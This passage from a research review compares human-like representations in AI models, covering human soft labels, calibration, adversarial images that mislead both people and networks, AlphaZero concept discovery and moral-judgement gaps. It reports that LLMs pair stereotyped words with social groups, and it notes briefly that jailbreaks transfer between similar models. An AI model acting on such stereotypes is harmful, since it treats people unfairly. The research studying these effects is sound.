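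Training on soft concept labels again helped models handle individual people's uncertain marks, even under the broad reading, which was the hardest case. Training on species averages also helped, even though the test used individual marks.

### Whether people's stated probabilities are accurate

To avoid guessing what annotators meant, Collins and colleagues built an interface in which people select the plausible options and drag a bar for each to show how likely it is. They used it to collect a dataset called CUB-S. Each of 89 online participants described two birds in all 28 respects, which gave 4,984 soft labels. The concept models had repeatedly got about half of the images wrong.

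A person's probabilities are calibrated if, among all the things they call 80% likely, about 80% turn out to be true. The researchers measured this with expected calibration error, which groups the answers by stated probability and averages the gap in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{share true}_b - \text{average probability}_b\,\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. Most participants seemed reasonably well calibrated, and a few were very poorly calibrated.

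The score overstates their calibration, however, because most attributes are obviously absent. Suppose someone correctly gives 0% to 90 attributes, such as purple wings, and 80% to ten others, of which six are present. The person is overconfident by 20 points across the ten attributes that required thought, but the overall error is only 0.02. The researchers acknowledge that correct zeros improved the scores.

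Participants tended to give unlikely attributes too little probability and likely ones too much. The most common answers were 0 and 100, with another peak at 50, the interface's default value. Many people also gave the options for a single feature probabilities that added up to more than 100%. This was sometimes reasonable, since a wing can have two colours. Collins and colleagues suggest that people round their answers and leave out minor options to save effort.

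Some of the apparent errors may come from comparing answers with the average annotation for the species. A participant who says they don't know the shape of a hidden wing gives a sensible answer about the photograph but scores badly against that average.

The embedding models performed poorly when CUB-S was used for interventions. Some human answers turned a wrong prediction into a right one, and others did the reverse. Models trained on the older marks did somewhat better but did not fully recover. Even under the idealised policy, some corrections made predictions worse, so a system may need to learn whose answers to trust and about which concepts.

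Another option is to ask people for less precise answers. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) avoided numerical estimates because psychologists have found that people are bad at giving them. Their 480 participants looked at images of digits and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten possible digits. Counting "unsure" as a full "yes" or as half of one made little difference to the networks trained on these answers. The value given to "probably" mattered more in CUB, which makes sense because each digit label averaged about six people's answers and was used only for training, whereas an intervention puts one person's answer directly into the model.

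### Recent systems and the source of their uncertainty

Several recent concept models described as uncertainty-aware mostly use uncertainty estimates from machines rather than people. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026), the language model GPT-3 proposes concepts for each category, and a vision model looks for them in each image and assigns each a confidence score. The method keeps the concepts that score above a threshold, which it sets on held-out images so that the selected concepts are, on average, relevant to the category, representative of it and not redundant.

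The uncertainty here is the vision model's confidence, not that of people or the language model. The mathematical guarantee covers the three average scores, which other models compute, but not whether a person would see the concept in the picture. After filtering, every concept label is 0 or 1 again, so the final model gets no information about which cases were borderline.

On CUB, the method identified 75.5% of birds correctly, compared with 74.4% for the best earlier method. Accuracy on the worst category stayed at 20% without the extra training images that the method creates by pasting in patches showing rare concepts, and rose to 25% with them. These results support the method as a better way to filter and supplement machine-made labels, which is a different goal from matching human uncertainty.

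*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) uses the model's confidence in each concept, learned from yes-or-no annotations. This confidence may not resemble a person's. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) shows examples where ProbCBM, an earlier model designed to represent uncertainty, assigned high confidence to concepts that were hard to see in the picture.

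Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, did use human uncertainty. They gave three open language models a list of the attributes annotators had reported for a bird in the CUB dataset, without the picture, and asked which of seven to nine species it was. In one condition, they added the annotators' certainty ratings as words, such as "probably", so nobody had to convert them to numbers.

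The marks raised the models' scores by 2.0 to 7.8 points on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that gives each species equal weight. The scores of two other models, which could also see the picture, changed by only −0.1 to 2.1 points. Human uncertainty seems most useful to a model that has no direct access to the evidence.

### Human uncertainty or softer labels in general

The best way to find out whether the human part matters is to compare human soft labels with artificial ones. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, did this using CIFAR-10H and their own dataset, CIFAR-10S. For CIFAR-10S, each annotator gave probabilities for the one or two likeliest categories and ruled out impossible ones. The researchers then trained networks with different labels on 900 photographs. Lower is better in every column, and the test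 labels come from CIFAR-10H:

| Labels on the 900 photographs | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Loss under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2.03 | 0.277 | 15.5 |
| Random | 1.77 | 0.226 | 13.5 |
| Uniform | 1.60 | 0.203 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10H, about 51 people per photograph | 1.33 | 0.201 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10S, about six people per photograph | 1.37 | 0.203 | 8.9 |

Uniform labels improved calibration as much as human labels did. They also accounted for about 60% of the improvement in cross-entropy and most of the reduction in loss under attack, where the remaining differences are within the margin of error. Only the remaining 40% or so of the cross-entropy improvement clearly depended on what people had said. Labels from six people who gave probabilities were about as useful as labels from 51 people who each picked one category, although giving probabilities took considerably longer per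 answer.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, found a larger role for human labels. They trained one kind of network on 8,000 CIFAR-10H photographs and tested it on the other 2,000. Mixup, one of the methods they compared, blends pairs of photographs and their labels. The last column shows how closely the networks' uncertainty followed people's:

| Training labels | Cross-entropy with human answers | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Correlation with human uncertainty |
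|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7 | 0.070 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9 | 0.060 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 88.2 | 0.098 | 0.25 |
| Human soft labels | 0.510 | 86.9 | 0.019 | 0.39 |

Here smoothing barely improved calibration, and it made the networks' uncertainty less like people's. The two studies' results may differ because they applied the artificial labels to different kinds of pictures. People had disagreed about most of the 900 photographs in the 2022 study, so even a uniform label marked a picture as ambiguous. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh smoothed every label equally, including those of obvious ships. Good calibration may therefore require knowing which pictures people find hard, but not exactly what people mistake them for.

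Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also shuffled the human labels among all the photographs, and accuracy fell to 12%, close to guessing. But the shuffle gave many photographs of cats the labels of ships, which destroyed the right answers along with the uncertainty, so the drop is not strong evidence that human uncertainty improves accuracy. Shuffling labels only among photographs with the same majority answer would be a fairer test.

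Peterson and colleagues had already tried something similar by giving every photograph in a category that category's average human label. On new photographs, cross-entropy for one network, VGG, was 0.62 with hard labels, 0.56 with mixup, 0.51 with category averages and 0.49 with individual human labels. Most of the improvement over hard labels therefore came from information about which categories people tend to confuse, such as cats and dogs. In another network, mixup did better than individual human labels, at 0.45 against 0.49. Human labels had a clearer advantage when the test measured agreement with people, which is what training on those labels optimizes.

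Collecting several human answers can also correct wrong labels, which would improve accuracy even with hard labels. Pavlovic and colleagues separated this effect from that of softness by comparing human soft labels with hard labels based on the same people's majority answers. They used ordinary handwritten digits and a synthetic set of ambiguous ones, whose original soft labels came from a neural network. People's majority answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the ordinary digits and about 33% of the synthetic ones.

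On synthetic digits that everyone agreed about, corrected labels raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points, and soft labels added another 4 to 7. On synthetic digits that people disagreed about, corrected labels added only 1 to 4 points, and soft labels another 4 to 6. Soft labels had their largest effect on how closely a network's probabilities matched people's. For ordinary digits that people disagreed about, the divergence between the network's probabilities and people's fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft labels in the best network. The divergence hardly changed for digits that everyone agreed about.

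The network-made soft labels are a useful control because they did not come from people. On the synthetic digits that people disagreed about, they produced a divergence of 1.61, compared with 0.91 for hard majority labels and 0.48 for human soft labels. They therefore did worse than hard labels, but partly because many of them favoured the wrong digit. The networks were small and the task simple, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger models.

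For ordinary labels, then, softening in general explains much of the reduction in overconfidence and probably most of the small gain against weak attacks. Making a model unsure about the same cases as people, and between the same alternatives, requires people's answers. As with AligNet, this uncertainty could make a model easier to supervise.

The evidence for concept models is thinner. Collins and colleagues trained better models with simulated uncertainty, but it consisted of random numbers rather than people's actual doubts. It probably worked by exposing the models to values between 0 and 1, as the example with the extra term would suggest, which requires no human data. Chatterjee and colleagues ran the right kind of control in a separate scene-recognition task, shuffling confidence scores among the attributes of each image. Correctly matched scores beat shuffled ones by 14 to 20 points,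 but the scores came from a vision model. The human confidence ratings for birds barely predicted whether a model's answer would be right, scoring 0.56 and 0.47 for two models where chance is 0.5. Shuffling "guessing", "probably" and "definitely" among each bird's attributes would show whether the models benefit from what the annotators were unsure about or only from seeing any expression of doubt.

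## Where likeness to humans brings errors or sets a limit

Human soft labels helped in those experiments partly because people are good at recognising cats, ships and digits. People are worse at judging strangers fairly, and few have any intuition about how proteins fold. A model that represents these things the way people do may be less safe or less useful as a result.

### Biases learned from human text

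Psychologists measure unspoken bias with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words by pressing keys. Someone may identify "tulip" as a flower faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words rather than unpleasant ones. Psychologists count that difference as an association between flowers and pleasantness. They also find associations between social groups and stereotypes, even in people who report egalitarian views.

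*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) reported similar associations in word vectors learned from ordinary text. These vectors place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so they pick up whatever associations the text contains. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes a growing view that people's implicit biases arise in much the same way, from noticing which things tend to occur together. If so, a model that matched all of people's associations would have these biases too.

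Apsel and Jones measured such biases in language models from four companies, using a test that Bai and colleagues had designed. The model receives a shuffled list of words, for example half about careers and half about family, and must write one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, next to each. As *Could you be wrong* (2025) explains, researchers call the resulting bias implicit partly because the model outputs nothing but the pairings. For this example, the score is

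$$s = \frac{\text{career words paired with Ben}}{\text{all career words}} + \frac{\text{family words paired with Julia}}{\text{all family words}} - 1$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. The researchers tested 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs for each. They compared models with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering:

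| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| All four | 0.488 | 0.299 |

An average of 0.488 means the models followed the stereotype for about 74% of the words. Reasoning reduced this to about 65%, but nearly all of the change came from two families. The GPT row compares two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The Claude row is a cleaner test of reasoning because it compares one model, Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on and off. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

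Reasoning did not weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words such as "cause", which people rate as neutral but which tend to occur near words for bad things, and found no similar reduction. One plausible explanation is that safety training taught some models to avoid stereotypes, and that reasoning makes them more likely to apply this training but leaves the associations in place. If so, a model that answers without reasoning could still act on them.

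Asking a model directly about its bias is a poor way to detect it. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias in models' answers to explicit questions, but in word association tests the models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", regardless of language.

Such associations could distort what a system learns from human ratings. Suppose a hiring system predicts ratings by similarity, like the agents that Wynn and colleagues studied, and has seen only one successful manager, a man rated +2. If it represents a new male candidate as 0.6 similar to that manager and an equally qualified woman as 0.4 similar, it predicts +1.2 for him and +0.8 for her. The system would be applying a stereotype through the same generalization by similarity that extends a lesson from dogs to lizards.

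These studies did not vary how human-like the models were, so they do not show that making models more human-like would make them more biased. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn only that human-aligned models may reflect or amplify social biases in human data. To find out whether more human-like models are also more biased, researchers could run the word association test on the 77 language models that Studdiford and colleagues compared with people.

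### Images that mislead people as well as models

People seem immune to the small changes that fool networks, which is part of the case for human-like vision. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They searched for changes that would fool ten image classifiers at once, after adding a layer to each classifier that blurred the edges of the picture as the eye does. They then showed 38 people the altered pictures, each for about 63 milliseconds, and asked, for example, whether the picture showed a cat or a dog. The control pictures had the same pattern of changes turned upside down, which added as much noise without pushing networks towards the wrong answer.

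People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment with the same design. But the changes were large, at 32 brightness steps out of 255, and might have hidden parts of the picture that people needed. Consistent with this, people who had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

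Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with smaller changes and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw pairs of differently altered copies of the same picture, such as an omelette. One copy might, for instance, be altered to make networks classify it as a cat and the other to make them classify it as a truck. People asked which copy looked more like a cat tended to choose the first, while those asked about a truck tended to choose the second. General blurring or noise cannot explain this, because only the question changed, not the pictures.

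The effect was small. With changes of two steps out of 255, people's choices matched the alteration on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that wasn't used to make the pictures matched it on 85.3%. Averaged over changes of 2 to 16 steps, people were about 5 to 7 points above chance. The changes biased people's forced choices, but people rarely misclassified a single altered picture.

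Earlier work had disputed whether people and networks agree about such images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that agreement fell nearly to chance once researchers controlled which images and answers people saw. People had apparently been guessing from superficial features such as colour. That criticism mainly concerned more conspicuous images, and the paired design used in 2023 addresses part of it. Shared perception is still limited, however. Reznik and colleagues found that even networks trained to resist attacks predict people's choices less well than other people do.

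Pictures altered to fool a network may also mislead people more if the network is more human-like. Veerabadran and colleagues compared two networks of nearly equal accuracy, one of which relied somewhat more on shape, as people do. When people compared pictures altered using each network, they more often chose those from the shape-reliant one as looking like the intended category. But when each network's pictures were tested separately, the difference between the networks was not statistically significant, and two networks are too few to show a general rule.

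*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv et al., 2023) gives stronger evidence. Small image changes found with ordinary networks left people's answers stable, but changes of similar size found with adversarially trained networks strongly disrupted them. People were almost as sensitive to these changes as the networks were. Adversarial training had made the networks ignore many changes that people ignore, and an attacker who searched the remaining ones found changes that people noticed too.

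This protects well against invisible attacks, but it weakens human review as a backup, since a picture that fools the model may also fool the reviewer. It also makes a robust network useful for misleading people. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make him or her look more trustworthy. They did not test this, but even a small effect on each viewer could matter if millions saw the picture.

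Some of these cases are not clearly mistakes. Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label people had given the original picture. But if a change makes most people see a different animal, the original label may no longer be right for the altered picture.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) reports that jailbreaks transfer more readily between models with similar representations. Training many models towards the same table of human similarity judgements would probably also make them more like each other, so one successful attack might work on more of them.

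### When the machine has the better concepts

Sucholutsky and Griffiths limit their argument to tasks that people design or can easily solve. They say human representations are not helpful in protein folding, drug design and social network analysis, where a model should instead match the laws that govern the system. For example, rotating a molecule does not change its properties, and building that fact into a network can help it in ways that human similarity judgements could not.

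Chess is easier to study, because people have developed concepts for it over centuries and programs now play it far better than people do. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many close matches between its internal representations and human chess concepts. Humans and machines apparently need some of the same concepts to play well.

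A network's representations may match human concepts less closely in its deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes on another chess program, which plays at grandmaster level. The probes detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in a late one (chance is about 50%). The researchers conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. But the drop does not show that human concepts are unimportant to the program's strength, because the network may have already used them in earlier layers and kept only what it needed to choose a move.

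In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers treated a direction in the network's internal vectors as a candidate concept if the preferred continuation scored higher on it than inferior ones at every step. They searched for directions that used as few of the network's units as possible.

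The researchers then checked whether a candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students learned more from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates, though many may have been familiar concepts or ones that applied to a single position.

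To estimate whether a concept was new to people, the researchers tried to rebuild its vector $v$ from the main directions in AlphaZero's representations of human games, $u^h_i$, and from those in its representations of its own games, $u^a_i$. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

$$N = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u^h_i \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u^a_i \Big\rVert^2$$

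A positive score means AlphaZero's games explain the concept better than human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took the final test. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

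| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The overall share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the mixture of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.32 if the concepts count as independent observations. With an error that large, the evidence for an improvement is much weaker, though still suggestive.

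The grandmasters may also have learned only to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for such moves. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the artificial students did, would help distinguish the two explanations.

One puzzle shows how human principles can keep a player from finding a stronger plan. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square that helped control the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could later sacrifice its queen, the most valuable piece, for a long-term advantage. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game. A program trained to share the grandmaster's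 sense of which positions are alike might have missed the plan.

In this experiment, people came to understand the machine better by learning its concepts, without any change to the machine. This is encouraging for oversight of systems that outperform people, but the conditions were favourable. The students were grandmasters, among the best players in the world, and the researchers had selected concepts that another network could learn. Even then, the grandmasters learned from examples, and the researchers warn that their descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete. A person might therefore be able to predict what a system will do without being able to explain why.

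### Whose judgements a model should match

Models are usually compared with averages of human judgements, and an average may not match any one person's judgement. If half of a group rate the similarity between smacking a child and hitting an adult at 0.9, and the other half rate it at 0.1, the average is 0.5, which is 0.4 away from everyone's rating. Sucholutsky and Griffiths acknowledge that their own data have this limit.

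*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) examines moral disagreement between people. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgements from other users, an average of 32 per dilemma. One user, for example, asks whether it is acceptable not to pay for a brother's graduate studies. The researchers had a language model rewrite each post and kept only the rewrites that no longer resembled forum posts, so that the models they tested could not recall the answers.

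They asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. If $P_i^{\text{human}}$ is the share of people who found the behaviour in dilemma $i$ acceptable and $P_i^{\text{model}}$ is the share of a model's answers that did, the gap is

$$\Delta_i = \lvert P_i^{\text{human}} - P_i^{\text{model}} \rvert$$

The models matched people well when at least 90% of people agreed. For the GPT models, the average gap over all dilemmas was 0.25, but it rose to about 0.34 where people were almost evenly split. If people split 50–50, a gap of 0.34 means a model gave one answer 84% of the time.

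The gap could widen even if the models held the same values as people. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have almost no gap where people agree and a gap of nearly 0.5 where they are split. One person asked the same question 32 times would probably produce a similar pattern. But a single model may advise millions of people, so its consistent answer to a question that divides people could have far more influence than any one person's.

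The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did, relying too heavily on the most common human values. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 kinds. Each group's ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions by models and 35.2% by people, and the two lists shared nine values. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

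All the judgements came from one English-language forum, and the researchers caution that they probably reflect Western norms. Differences between cultures may be larger. Words for common actions aligned relatively poorly in the earlier comparison of 41 languages, so speakers of different languages may divide up actions differently before they judge them.

### Matching groups and leaving out flaws

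One response is to align a model with particular people or groups. Russo and colleagues first told models to answer as forum members of a given age and gender, which did no better than asking the GPT models directly. Combining answers from several models reduced the average gap to 0.22. Their own method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, estimates how often people mention each value when discussing a topic. It then repeatedly draws a few values at random according to those frequencies and tells the model to judge the dilemma with those values in mind. This reduced the average gap to 0.08, and the gap on the most divided dilemmas from 0.31 to 0.05.

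When the researchers used the same procedure but drew from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory instead of detailed human values, the gap on divided questions did not shrink. The detailed values therefore seem to have mattered, beyond any effect of random prompts making a model's answers more varied. The method also worked on 300 new dilemmas that were not used to develop it, reducing the gap from 0.24 to 0.11.

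Users normally see one answer rather than 32, so the researchers combined several sets of values into a single reply and asked 100 people to compare it with an ordinary one. People rated the combined reply as more pluralistic but preferred it only 51.6% of the time. Evidently, matching how a population's answers vary does not necessarily give one person better advice.

Aligning a model with an individual requires much more data from that person. Rating every pair among the 50 actions Wynn and colleagues used would take 1,225 judgements, or over three hours at ten seconds each. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that their theory applies to individuals as well as groups, but that it is hard to collect many similarity judgements from one person. Sharing one representation among users, as in the robotics method *SIRL*, reduces this burden but does not work if people divide up the situation differently.

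Another response is to copy the structure of human knowledge without its flaws. Averaging over many people only removes errors that differ from person to person, and leaves those that most people share, such as a common stereotype. It also removes the disagreements that Russo and colleagues wanted to keep. AligNet preserves much of what a network has already learned, but it does not separate good human judgements from bad ones.

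Developers have mostly tried to correct social bias during or after training. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* cites earlier findings that reducing explicit bias can increase implicit bias. It can also be hard to tell which associations are flaws. In tests by Apsel and Jones, reasoning had almost no effect on bias about skin tone. They suggest this is because words such as "dark" and "light" have good and bad associations unrelated to people. Removing those associations entirely would also remove ordinary knowledge, such as why someone might avoid a dark street. A developer who kept them would need another way to stop the model from applying them to skin.
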